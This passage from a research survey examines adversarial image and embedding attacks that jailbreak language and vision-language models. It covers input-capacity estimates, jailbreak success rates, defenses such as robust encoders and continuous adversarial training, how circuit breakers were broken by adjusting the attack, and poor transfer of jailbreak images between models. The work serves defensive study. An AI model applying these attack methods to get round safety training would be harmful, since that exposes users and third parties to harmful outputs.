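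However, the token figure depends heavily on the search and the target. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that prompts of up to ten tokens could make a model predict the actual next token of a Wikipedia text more than 97 percent of the time. Four or fewer were enough for some of the tokens that had initially been least likely. The repetition shortcut in *Claudini*, where 15 input tokens forced ten random ones, implies a resistance of only about 1.5. Fort's search on a tiny model was unlikely to find such a shortcut.

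### Possible pictures and possible texts

Qi and colleagues made a similar count for MiniGPT-4, where a picture takes up as many positions as 32 text tokens. The picture has 150,528 brightness values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷, possible pictures. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 tokens. That is about 1.2 million bits for the picture and 425 for the text, or 479 for the text with the real vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

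A perturbation budget leaves most of this freedom in place. A budget of 16/255 allows 33 choices for each brightness value, or log₂ 33 ≈ 5.0 bits, though fewer if the value starts near black or white. The whole picture still offers about 759,000 bits, more than 1,500 times as many as the text.

If the number of bits decided the outcome, looser budgets would make the attack more successful. The table compares the number of bits with three of Qi and colleagues' results for MiniGPT-4.

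| Budget | Bits per brightness value | Disinformation requests | Violence and crime requests | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 5.0 | 58.9% | 80.0% | 53.6% |
| 32/255 | 6.0 | 74.4% | 87.3% | 59.4% |
| 64/255 | 7.0 | 84.4% | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| None | 8.0 | 91.1% | 84.0% | 66.0% |

Success on disinformation rose steadily with the budget, but success on violence and crime peaked at 32/255. There were few requests, so some of this may be chance. Even the tightest budget let the attacker control hundreds of thousands of bits, which may have been well above the amount needed.

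Bailey and colleagues' image attacks are harder for this view to explain. Attacks that could change every brightness value in the picture by up to 2/255 mostly failed, while attacks that could freely set the values in a patch covering 7 percent of the picture nearly always worked. The first kind had five possible levels for each value, or 2.3 bits. The second had 8 bits for each value in the patch, which averages 0.56 bits per value over the whole picture. The patch attacks were therefore far more successful with a quarter as many bits. How far the attacker can change each value evidently matters too. Fort's law doesn't include this because Fort's perturbations had no size limit, and Fort left limited perturbations to future work.

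The law has not been tested on encoded images, because Fort changed embeddings directly, with no encoder in between. MiniGPT-4's 32 image vectors can vary in at most 24,576 independent directions, and Fort's Pythia models needed between 15 and 24 embedding numbers per output token. If the law held for encoded images, an attacker might be able to use one image to control between 1,000 and 1,700 output tokens exactly.

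### How much text one vector can hold

Later research on text compression has measured nearly the same quantity as κ in larger models. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, put one vector in front of a text and adjusted it until the frozen model could reproduce the text. They lengthened the text until the model predicted fewer than 99 percent of the tokens correctly. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a single vector held 1,568 tokens of text from published books, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, which the model can't predict from its knowledge of language.

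The two limits are much closer when measured in bits. Kuratov and colleagues added up the surprisal of each token (how improbable it was under the model) with and without the vector, and called the difference the information gain. On average, the vector reduced total surprisal by about 4,900 bits for the book texts and 4,500 for the random words. The model could reproduce a text perfectly if the text's total surprisal was below the model's limit, so a predictable text can be much longer than a random one.

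The vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, so it uses about 14 input bits for each bit of information gain on random words. The comparison is rough, but this is close to the lowest resistance Fort found. The model here is nearly three times the size of the largest Pythia that Fort tested.

Kuratov and colleagues also found that capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. In Pythia-160M, 32 vectors held 2,016 tokens, nearly the longest input the model accepts. In a 1-billion-weight Llama model, 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens, slightly fewer per vector than one vector could hold alone.

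Fort's linear law can hold only over a limited range. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of input-output pairs a transformer can memorize through a tuned prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. They also proved that, if the vectors have a maximum size, every transformer has a ceiling that no prompt length can overcome. The proof doesn't show that a picture comes close to that ceiling.

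Proportionality also depends on how the model produces its output. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025), the model had to produce the whole text in one pass instead of token by token. It produced only a single correct token when given one trained vector, but hundreds when given two.

Kuratov and colleagues' 99 percent threshold was less strict than it sounds. They gave the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one mistake couldn't affect the next prediction. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) showed that the remaining errors were mostly in the first two tokens. When the model had to generate the text by itself, it went wrong at once and rarely recovered. In one comparison, vectors for 1,568 tokens scored 99.96 percent with the correct earlier tokens supplied but only 40 percent without them. In another, the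 score without them was about 1 percent.

Tarasov and colleagues instead added the target's tokens one at a time, continuing only while the model reproduced all of them exactly. Llama 3.1 8B reached an average of 1,438 tokens this way, so exact control over long outputs is possible. Tokens to which the model assigned low probability generally took more optimization steps to add, which again suggests that the target's information content is a better measure than its length.

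The results of Tarasov and colleagues also suggest why χ is so far above 1. Starting from the same vector but using different step sizes, they found several vectors that reproduced a text equally well. These lay farther from each other than from the starting point, in largely unrelated directions. When many different inputs produce the same output, much of the attacker's freedom to vary the input adds no control over the output.

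### Why resistance differs between models

Fort described the resistance χ as remarkably constant at about 16 to 25, but that range covers only the Pythia models. χ was 28.9 for TinyStories-33M, which is smaller than the smallest Pythia. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, two Microsoft models each with 1.3 billion weights and embeddings of 2,048 numbers, had resistances of 49.0 and 26.8. Their embeddings have the same number of bits, so that number can't explain the difference between them.

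The results for Pythia allow a check against Kuratov and colleagues' random-word test.

| Model | Numbers per embedding | Random tokens fixed by one embedding (Fort) | χ (Fort) | Random-word tokens held by one vector (Kuratov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 | 139 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 | 141 |

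The two tests use different success criteria, and random words are easier to predict than random tokens. Both tests still show a large increase up to 1.4 billion weights and little or none after that, even though the largest model has longer embeddings.

The gaps between model families are wider. Kuratov and colleagues compared five models with 1 to 1.4 billion weights and embeddings of 2,048 numbers. One vector held 128 tokens of book text in OPT, 160 in Pythia, 384 in OLMo, and 512 in both Sheared-LLaMA and Llama 3.2. They attribute the newer models' higher capacity to better training and design. If so, a better-trained model may give an attacker more precise control per vector.

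The layers after the embedding also affect how many tokens one input vector can hold. Tarasov and colleagues removed all but the first layers of several models and briefly retrained what was left. In Qwen3-8B, one vector held 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The vector was the same size each time, so capacity depends on how much computation the model can use to unpack it.

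Some of the differences come from the optimizer, not the model. Tarasov and colleagues raised the capacity of Pythia-1.4B from 188 to 558 tokens by changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. They raised the capacity of SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 to 957 tokens by optimizing 256 coordinates together with the mapping from those coordinates to the vector, although the model still received one vector of the usual size. Fort used the same learning rate for nearly all the experiments, so some models may look resistant because that rate suited them badly. A measured χ shows how much input was enough for one optimizer, and a better optimizer could lower it. The weak text searches that Carlini and colleagues studied left the same uncertainty.

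### From exact tokens to broken refusals

Fort's models had between 33 million and 2.8 billion weights, and none was an aligned chat model. The target outputs were random tokens, so the experiments didn't test whether a model would abandon a refusal. Input vectors that an attacker can set freely can also make aligned models comply with harmful requests, but that result doesn't show how the amount of input needed grows.

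Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much less control a jailbreak needs than making the model output an arbitrary text. Specifying a random ten-token text takes about 156 bits, which would require more than 80 input tokens at Fort's average rate. But suppose a model already starts its answer with a particular affirmative opening once in 1,000 tries. Making that opening likely then takes only about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, however many tokens it contains.

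Research on the internals of chat models also suggests that refusal is easy to change. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarizes work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight models. They also found that GCG's suffixes work by suppressing this direction.

If a jailbreak needs so little input, a short text may provide enough, and the much larger capacity of an image would add little. Differences in success would then depend more on how well the attacker can search for an input that works. With Chameleon's real tokenizer, for example, image attacks succeeded less often than GCG's text attacks, although an image provided 13,312 bits and a text only about 300. The amount of input is more likely to matter when the attacker wants the model to produce an exact output.

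Exact control can even hinder a jailbreaker. Tarasov and colleagues placed a vector trained to reproduce a passage before that passage and tested Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a situation continues. Accuracy fell from 61.9 to 40.8 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test that required written answers, the model gave almost no usable answers with these vectors, while a random vector did little harm. This damage would matter to a user who wants instructions from the model, but not to a third party who only needs it to produce one fixed sentence.

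## The view that the weakness comes from training

The fourth view is that attacks succeed because training never covered optimized pictures. MiniGPT-4's encoder learned from ordinary pictures and its language model learned refusal from written requests, but nobody trained either of them on optimized pictures. If this view is right, training on such pictures should reduce the weakness. Retraining does not change the smoothness of a picture or the number of values an attacker can set in it, so if retraining alone makes attacks fail, neither property can be the whole explanation.

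### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and correcting it. If θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for an input, *y* for the right output and δ for a change within the perturbation budget ε, it looks for the weights that achieve

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ; *x* + δ, *y*)

The inner maximization is the attack, usually a few steps of projected gradient descent, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces. Because the weights keep changing, the developer has to compute new attacks throughout training.

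For example, suppose a model assigns each request a number and refuses if the number is above 0.45. It refuses a harmful request at 0.50, but an attacker who can shift the number by up to 0.10 can lower it to 0.40, and the model complies. Adversarial training finds this attack and lowers the threshold to 0.39. The model now refuses the attacked request, but it also refuses a harmless request at 0.42, and an attacker who can shift the number by 0.20 can still get the harmful request through at 0.30. Real training can also change how the network computes the number, so the trade-off needn't be this harsh, but experiments still find both refusals of harmless requests and successful larger attacks.

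### Robust encoders

LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model from 2023, takes its encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Many other models use the same encoder, so a more robust version could protect all of them. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made one with a method called FARE. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the copy in training, FARE minimizes

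max over *z* of ‖φ(*z*) − φ₀(*x*)‖²

for each training picture *x*, where *z* can be any picture within the perturbation budget of *x*. Even the worst nearby picture should produce roughly the vectors that the original encoder gave for *x*. The unaltered picture is one of the permitted choices of *z*, so its vectors stay nearly the same too. Developers can therefore swap in the new encoder without retraining the projector or the language model. An older method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to label attacked pictures correctly, but this distorted its vectors, and LLaVA then described even ordinary pictures worse.

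FARE takes about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, used adversarial training from the start. They trained a new CLIP-style encoder on about 5.8 billion samples, altering each picture so that it seemed to match the wrong caption. This took a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. They then built a LLaVA model called Δ²LLaVA, or Delta2, on this encoder and continued adversarial training during instruction tuning, teaching the model to predict the right next token even when pictures were altered to cause a wrong prediction. When they tried adversarial instruction tuning with the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model broke down completely.

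*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) compares the three models on two captioning tests and two tests of answering questions about pictures. The attacker has the weights, can change each brightness value by up to 4/255, and tries to make the output as wrong as possible. Under attack, LLaVA-1.5 scores 1.0 on average, the FARE version 20.1 and Delta2 61.5. These averages aren't percentages, because the captioning score can exceed 100. On VQAv2, one of the question tests, Delta2 drops from 69.5 percent correct on ordinary pictures to 61.0 percent under attack, while LLaVA-1.5 drops from more than 70 percent to almost zero.

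Robust models are somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, the FARE encoder lowered LLaVA's average on these pictures from 76.2 to 71.1. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Delta2 averaged 70.6, compared with 77.3 for ordinary LLaVA.

The comparison under attack exaggerates the difference between the two methods. Its scores for LLaVA-1.5 and FARE match those of Schlarmann and colleagues, while the Delta2 scores come from Wang and colleagues, who warn that they drew different pictures. The FARE encoder had also trained with a budget of only 2/255, and Delta2 with 8/255. Wang and colleagues tested a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 on the same pictures as their own models, and their scores give these averages:

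| Model | Ordinary pictures | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE encoder | 65.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| LLaVA with Wang and colleagues' encoder | 79.4 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| Delta2 (same encoder, attacks during instruction tuning) | 70.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 |

Wang and colleagues' encoder is still far ahead. It is also larger than CLIP's and was trained on different data with richer captions, which probably explains why the model in the third row beats LLaVA-1.5 on ordinary pictures. Without a comparison to a normally trained encoder of the same size, trained on the same data, it is unclear how much the adversarial training itself reduces performance on those pictures.

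Most of the robustness comes from the encoder. Also attacking the model during instruction tuning lowered scores on ordinary pictures by about nine points and helped only against the larger attack. A version that used a budget of 4/255 in this stage lost 1.5 points on ordinary pictures and gained about three under either attack.

Robust encoders also make it harder for an attacker to dictate a model's exact output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write one of six chosen sentences, using 25 pictures for each, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 10,000 attack steps. They succeeded all 150 times with the CLIP encoder and never with the FARE encoder trained at that budget. When Wang and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255 and used 60 pictures, the attack succeeded on 39 of them with FARE but only two with Delta2.

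This is good evidence for the training view. The image input was still continuous and the attacker had full access to the weights, yet attacks that had always worked now mostly failed. The evidence applies best to attacks by third parties who plant ordinary-looking pictures.

### Whether more reasoning helps

A developer might instead let the model think longer before it answers. When OpenAI's o1 models reasoned more, they better resisted many text attacks and most attacks with soft tokens of capped length. Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using a set of 200 pictures called Attack-Bard. Dong and colleagues made the pictures in 2023 by optimizing changes of up to 16/255 on several open models, so that Google's Bard chatbot would misidentify them. The pictures also fooled GPT-4V 45 percent of the time.

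With little reasoning, o1 mislabeled 46 percent of the attacked pictures. With the most reasoning shown, it still mislabeled 39 percent. Zaremba and colleagues concluded that more reasoning consistently improves robustness on these pictures, while McDonald and colleagues point out that the failure rate leveled off far above zero. More reasoning also made o1 better at labeling the unaltered pictures, so part of the improvement may not come from resisting attacks.

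McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation at answer time helps more when the model's training data resembles the parts of the attacked input. A model can reason about an instruction to ignore manipulation only if it can still follow instructions and recognize what is in the picture. They illustrate this with an attacked picture of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-1.5 described it as an abstract image of a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked to label the picture from that description alone, chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. Delta2 described a black bird, and Claude identified the species correctly from that description when it reasoned longer.

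#### Tests with access to the weights

McDonald and colleagues also attacked the three LLaVA models directly. In one example, they asked for the shape of a soccer ball in one word and optimized the picture to make the model answer "cube". To defend the model, they told it to trust the accompanying text over the picture if the two disagreed, and supplied a sentence that correctly called the ball round. They repeated this sentence up to five times as a crude way to add computation, since these models don't reason at length. The table gives the average number of attack steps before the model gave the wrong answer, up to a limit of 100, for questions about shape, color and texture on four pictures.

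| Model | 64/255, no defense | 64/255, sentence once | 64/255, five times | 16/255, no defense | 16/255, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 | over 100 | over 100 |

At the larger budget, the added text more than doubled the number of steps needed to attack Delta2 but made little difference to the other two. It helped FARE more at 16/255, which is closer to the size of the changes its encoder was trained on. Successful attacks on Delta2 turned the ball into something like a cube, whereas those on LLaVA-1.5 left it round and added noise.

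The test is some way from a practical defense, because the added sentence contains the right answer, which a real user wouldn't have, and repeating that answer isn't reasoning. The content of the sentence did matter, at least on the one picture McDonald and colleagues tried, where random words of the same length helped Delta2 less.

In a second experiment, the picture contained a written insult, and the attacker optimized the pixels to make the model repeat it. Telling the model to ignore text in the picture raised the attacker's loss on Delta2 from 12.4 to 21.1 after 300 steps, but had almost no effect on FARE and made LLaVA-1.5 easier to attack. Delta2 benefited only when the researchers had begun its answer with a proper description, which let it follow the instruction just by stopping. Each result is an average of two runs.

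#### Attack-Bard again

McDonald and colleagues then went back to the Attack-Bard pictures. They gave each model 30 possible labels and asked for an answer either at once or after a written description of the picture.

| Model | Unaltered, at once | Unaltered, after reasoning | Attacked, at once | Attacked, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
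| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The attack had no visible effect on Delta2, though it wasn't designed for that model. On attacked pictures, reasoning raised accuracy by 9.5 points for FARE, 11 for Delta2 and 6.5 for LLaVA-1.5. McDonald and colleagues require a significance level of 0.01, so they count only the first two as real improvements. LLaVA-1.5's gain has a *p*-value of 0.042, which would pass the more common threshold of 0.05. They also didn't test whether the gains differ from one another, and gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points amount to only 13 and 19 pictures. The table therefore supports the claim that reasoning helps robust models more, but not that it helps only them.

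Two much larger models with no reported adversarial training fit the pattern better. When the models chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, reasoning raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 27.0 to only 27.5 percent for Llama 3.2 Vision (90 billion weights) and from 13.0 to 18.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion weights). On unaltered pictures, reasoning raised their accuracy by 5 and 10.5 points, respectively.

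The most direct test used InternVL 3.5, a 2025 vision-language model built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 20B and trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues applied FARE to its encoder, with an extra term in the loss to preserve the encoder's behavior on ordinary pictures. They then forced both the original and altered models to use a fixed number of reasoning tokens before labeling each attacked picture, and averaged 30 runs. Reasoning for thousands of tokens improved accuracy substantially with the robust encoder but only slightly with the original one. On a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the robust model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded there was no snout, and gave the wrong answer.

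Since both versions have the same language model, size and data can't explain the difference. But greater robustness didn't always increase the benefit from reasoning. Encoders trained with a smaller budget made the model more accurate on attacked pictures when it hardly reasoned, and models with encoders trained at 4/255 gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the available improvement. These encoders had also lost more accuracy on ordinary pictures. Developers can apparently get some of the same protection either in training or at answer time, but reasoning can't recover details that the encoder has lost.

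### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training can also protect the language model itself. One way is to run a text attack such as GCG during training and teach the model to refuse the resulting prompts. R2D2, a method from early 2024, does this, but each attack needs about 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attack the embeddings of the request instead. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), pairs each harmful request with a refusal *y* and the beginning of a harmful answer *ŷ*.

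1. The inner optimization keeps the weights fixed and searches for a change δ to the request's embeddings *e* that makes *ŷ* as likely as possible. It takes ten signed gradient steps, and each token's embedding can move by at most 5 to 10 percent of the average embedding length, depending on the model.
2. The outer optimization keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
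3. The same update includes ordinary conversations, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Leaving out the limits that stop either part of the second step from going too far, the outer loss is

−Σ [log *p*(*y* | *e* + δ) − log *p*(*ŷ* | *e* + δ)] − Σ log *p*(*a* | *q*)

where the second sum runs over ordinary questions *q* and their answers *a*. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and penalizes the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

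The method needs little computation because gradient descent can adjust the input directly, which is also why images are easy to attack. One attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes, about 128 times fewer than R2D2 needs. A single training update took 3 seconds instead of R2D2's 26 minutes, though on a smaller batch, and Xhonneux and colleagues report that a complete run needs at least 299 times less computation. Continuity helps the defender here, because an attack must be fast to be practical at every training step.

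It isn't obvious that this should stop text attacks, because GCG adds new tokens, often far from anything in the request, while CAT only moves the existing embeddings a little. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on 40 harmful requests, using GCG and two attacks that produce readable prompts. Training on embeddings made all five models considerably more robust on average. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini resisted every attack in the main test after training with CAPO. But PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10 percent of requests after CAT and 40 percent after R2D2.

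In a control experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Google's Gemma model on the same objective without altering the embeddings. It became no more robust, which suggests that the improvement comes from the attacks. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. However, the *p*-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, so the relationship is less certain than the high correlation suggests.

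Some of the apparent safety came from superficial cues. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and the models learned to associate commands with refusal. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when ordered to, but answered a harmful request that began with a polite question. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own models, although these refused far fewer harmless commands. The problem had not shown up in standard knowledge tests because they don't use the chat format in which the model learned to refuse.

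### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why protection carries over from embeddings to text. They analyzed a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear steps, which reads example points and predicts a value for a new one. If it trains against changes of size ε to the embeddings, its error under attacks on the original inputs is at most about

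*C* · Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

Here the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. *C* grows with the strength of the attack. For a given matrix, a larger ε lowers this upper limit. The actual error may be well below the limit, and the constant remains however large ε becomes. The result therefore makes it plausible that protection transfers, but does not guarantee much for a real language model.

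The formula also suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values. Fu and Wang added a penalty on the spread of these values and called the new method ER-CAT. The table gives success rates for GCG on 100 harmful requests, with five tries each. Answer quality is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length.

| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Answer quality: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
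|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma, 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

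CAT reduced GCG's success on every model after at most 17 minutes of training, but it also made the answers much worse. Mistral's score dropped from 91 to 16 percent, a loss that multiple-choice tests might not show. ER-CAT recovered most of the loss for Vicuna, made it worse for Llama 3, and changed little for the last two models. Fu and Wang also tried six penalty strengths on Qwen2.5, and GCG still succeeded at least 14 percent of the time with each.

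*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduced WARDEN, which changes how training combines the losses by giving more weight to the attacked requests on which the model does worst. Each weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates training on the hardest cases. If τ = 1 and two requests have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88 percent of the weight.

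On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered the average success rate of four kinds of text input, including plain harmful requests, from 44.1 to 20.6 percent. Adding it to CAT lowered the average from 10.0 to 5.6 percent. MixAT, a 2025 method by Dékány and colleagues that trains on altered embeddings and text attacks together, had already reduced the average for Zephyr-7B to 1.25 percent, and adding WARDEN reduced it to zero. Each average covers only 40 requests, however, and zero successes in 40 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7 percent. On Llama 3, one version of CAT with WARDEN also reached zero, but the model then answered only 65 percent of a set of harmless requests. MixAT with WARDEN did better on that model, with an attack success rate of 1.25 percent and higher usefulness than MixAT alone.

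All three groups measured protection against text attacks on small models from 2023 and 2024, and none attached an image encoder to the trained models. Training on small changes to text embeddings may not cover image vectors, which usually lie in a different region.

### Larger changes and stronger attacks

Robust encoders are trained only on small changes to their inputs, but a jailbreaker can make large ones. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this partly by running Qi and colleagues' jailbreak attack against LLaVA-1.5 and counting how many of 40 harmful requests the model answered.

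| Perturbation budget | CLIP encoder | FARE encoder, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

The FARE encoder helped even when the attack's budget was 16 times the one used in training, although the attack had clearly begun to work at that level. It couldn't help with the 13 requests that LLaVA answered without an attack, because those failures come from the language model's weak refusals. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and say it may overstate robustness. A later result supports their caution. When Cui and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on Qwen2-VL, it almost never worked, but other image attacks succeeded on more than 80 percent of requests, so a model that withstands this attack can still be easy to jailbreak with an image.

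When McDonald and colleagues attacked Delta2 without the added text, even it gave a wrong answer about a picture within about 25 steps on average, at a perturbation budget of 64/255. They weren't trying to get harmful answers, so the result doesn't give a jailbreak rate for Delta2. But a budget of 64/255 still leaves most pictures recognizable, and a jailbreaker could use a larger one.

A defense can also look strong because it was tested with a weak attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the defense that later stopped most of Rando and colleagues' attacks on Chameleon. The paper also reported that the defense made a LLaVA model much harder to attack through images. Attacks with no limit on the embedding vectors succeeded on only 15.7 percent of requests for the defended Mistral-7B and 9.6 percent for the defended Llama 3 8B, which is surprisingly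 low for such unrestricted attacks.

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both rates to 100 percent with three changes. They used the sign of the gradient because the original attack was very sensitive to its step size. They also started from the embeddings of a meaningful instruction, because starting from a row of x's had caused the models to write more x's after the affirmative opening. These two changes raised the success rates to 57.2 and 51.7 percent. Finally, they generated 20 responses to each request during the attack and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful.

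Counting a request as broken if any response succeeds makes the attack look more effective, as it did in Schwinn and colleagues' earlier tests. But even the 50 to 60 percent from the first two changes is several times the original figure. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 responses that the judge had counted as harmful and found one mistake, on a request where other responses had succeeded. The same attack reached 100 percent on three models without the defense. Schwinn and Geisler consider free vectors an unrealistic threat to models with secret weights, but a useful check on claims of robustness. Their result doesn't show that a picture could do the same.

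Circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal states rather than training it against a search for the worst input. Schwinn and Geisler regard adversarial training as one of the few defenses that have held up under later testing, so their result doesn't count directly against FARE, Delta2 or CAT. But their result does mean that success rates reported by a defense's developers are provisional until other researchers have tried to break the defense.

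The history of image classifiers suggests that adversarial training alone won't solve the problem soon. McDonald and colleagues note that robustness remains unsolved even on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and that earlier work found existing methods very inefficient to scale up. The best ImageNet classifier that Zaremba and colleagues cite had about a billion weights and trained on about 5 billion examples. It labeled 83.9 percent of ordinary pictures correctly and 71 percent under attack at 4/255. Zaremba and colleagues also quote a 2024 talk in which Nicholas Carlini said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on the subject in ten years "and got nowhere".

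Zaremba and colleagues think the more basic difficulty is that developers have to decide in advance which changes to train against. If a picture should look ordinary, developers can reasonably set a small limit on how much each pixel changes. But no similar limit covers everything a jailbreaker might submit, and a model trained to ignore every large change to a picture would also ignore what the picture shows.

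## Whether attack images carry over to models with secret weights

Researchers computed most of the image attacks described so far using the target model's own weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so an outsider must either transfer an attack from an open-weight model or query the target repeatedly.

Estimating the gradient from queries alone is slow. To find the slope for each of the 150,528 brightness values in a MiniGPT-4 picture by changing one value at a time, an attacker would have to send 150,529 pictures for a single step. Changing many values at random takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate. The attacker also needs to see the loss, which depends on token probabilities, and many services return only text. The threat to closed models therefore depends mainly on transfer, and the early evidence for that was weak. In Qi and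 colleagues' small test, pictures made on MiniGPT-4 had at most a modest effect on another model.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on more than 40 open-weight models, including 18 they built themselves. Most of the models belonged to Prismatic, a suite that combines various encoders and language models under one training recipe, so the researchers could change one component at a time. They looked for universal jailbreak images using the same kind of loss as Bailey and colleagues, but summed it over all the attacked models as well as all the requests. The requests and target answers came from three collections, the largest with 48,000 training pairs. Claude 3 Opus then judged whether the models' answers to new requests were both harmful and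 useful, so an image that produced gibberish didn't count as a success.

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded on the model it targeted in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model.

Attacking several image classifiers at once often helps the attack carry over to others, so the researchers next optimized images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Surprisingly, jailbreaking eight models took about as many optimization steps as jailbreaking one.

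Attack images partly carried over between models that were almost copies of each other. Four models started from identical weights and differed only in whether their training included extra data. An image made on the model without the extra data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the model it was made on. Further training also weakened the effect. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data still partly worked after another quarter or half pass, but after three passes the score was about 40 percent, close to the 30 percent without an attack.

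A small change in training stopped attack images from transferring. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Images optimized on a model trained the second way had no effect on its counterpart trained the first way. Even an image optimized on eight close relatives of that counterpart failed against it, although the same approach worked almost perfectly on the other close relatives. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that transfer depends heavily on how the encoder's output enters the language model.

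Schaeffer and colleagues' results contradicted those of Niu and colleagues, who had reported earlier in 2024 that jailbreak images transferred between open models. Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and didn't report how often the models gave such answers without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried one of the published examples on the same model without the image, they got nearly the same harmful answer. They didn't claim that transfer was impossible, and noted that they had lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

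### Why the pictures fail elsewhere

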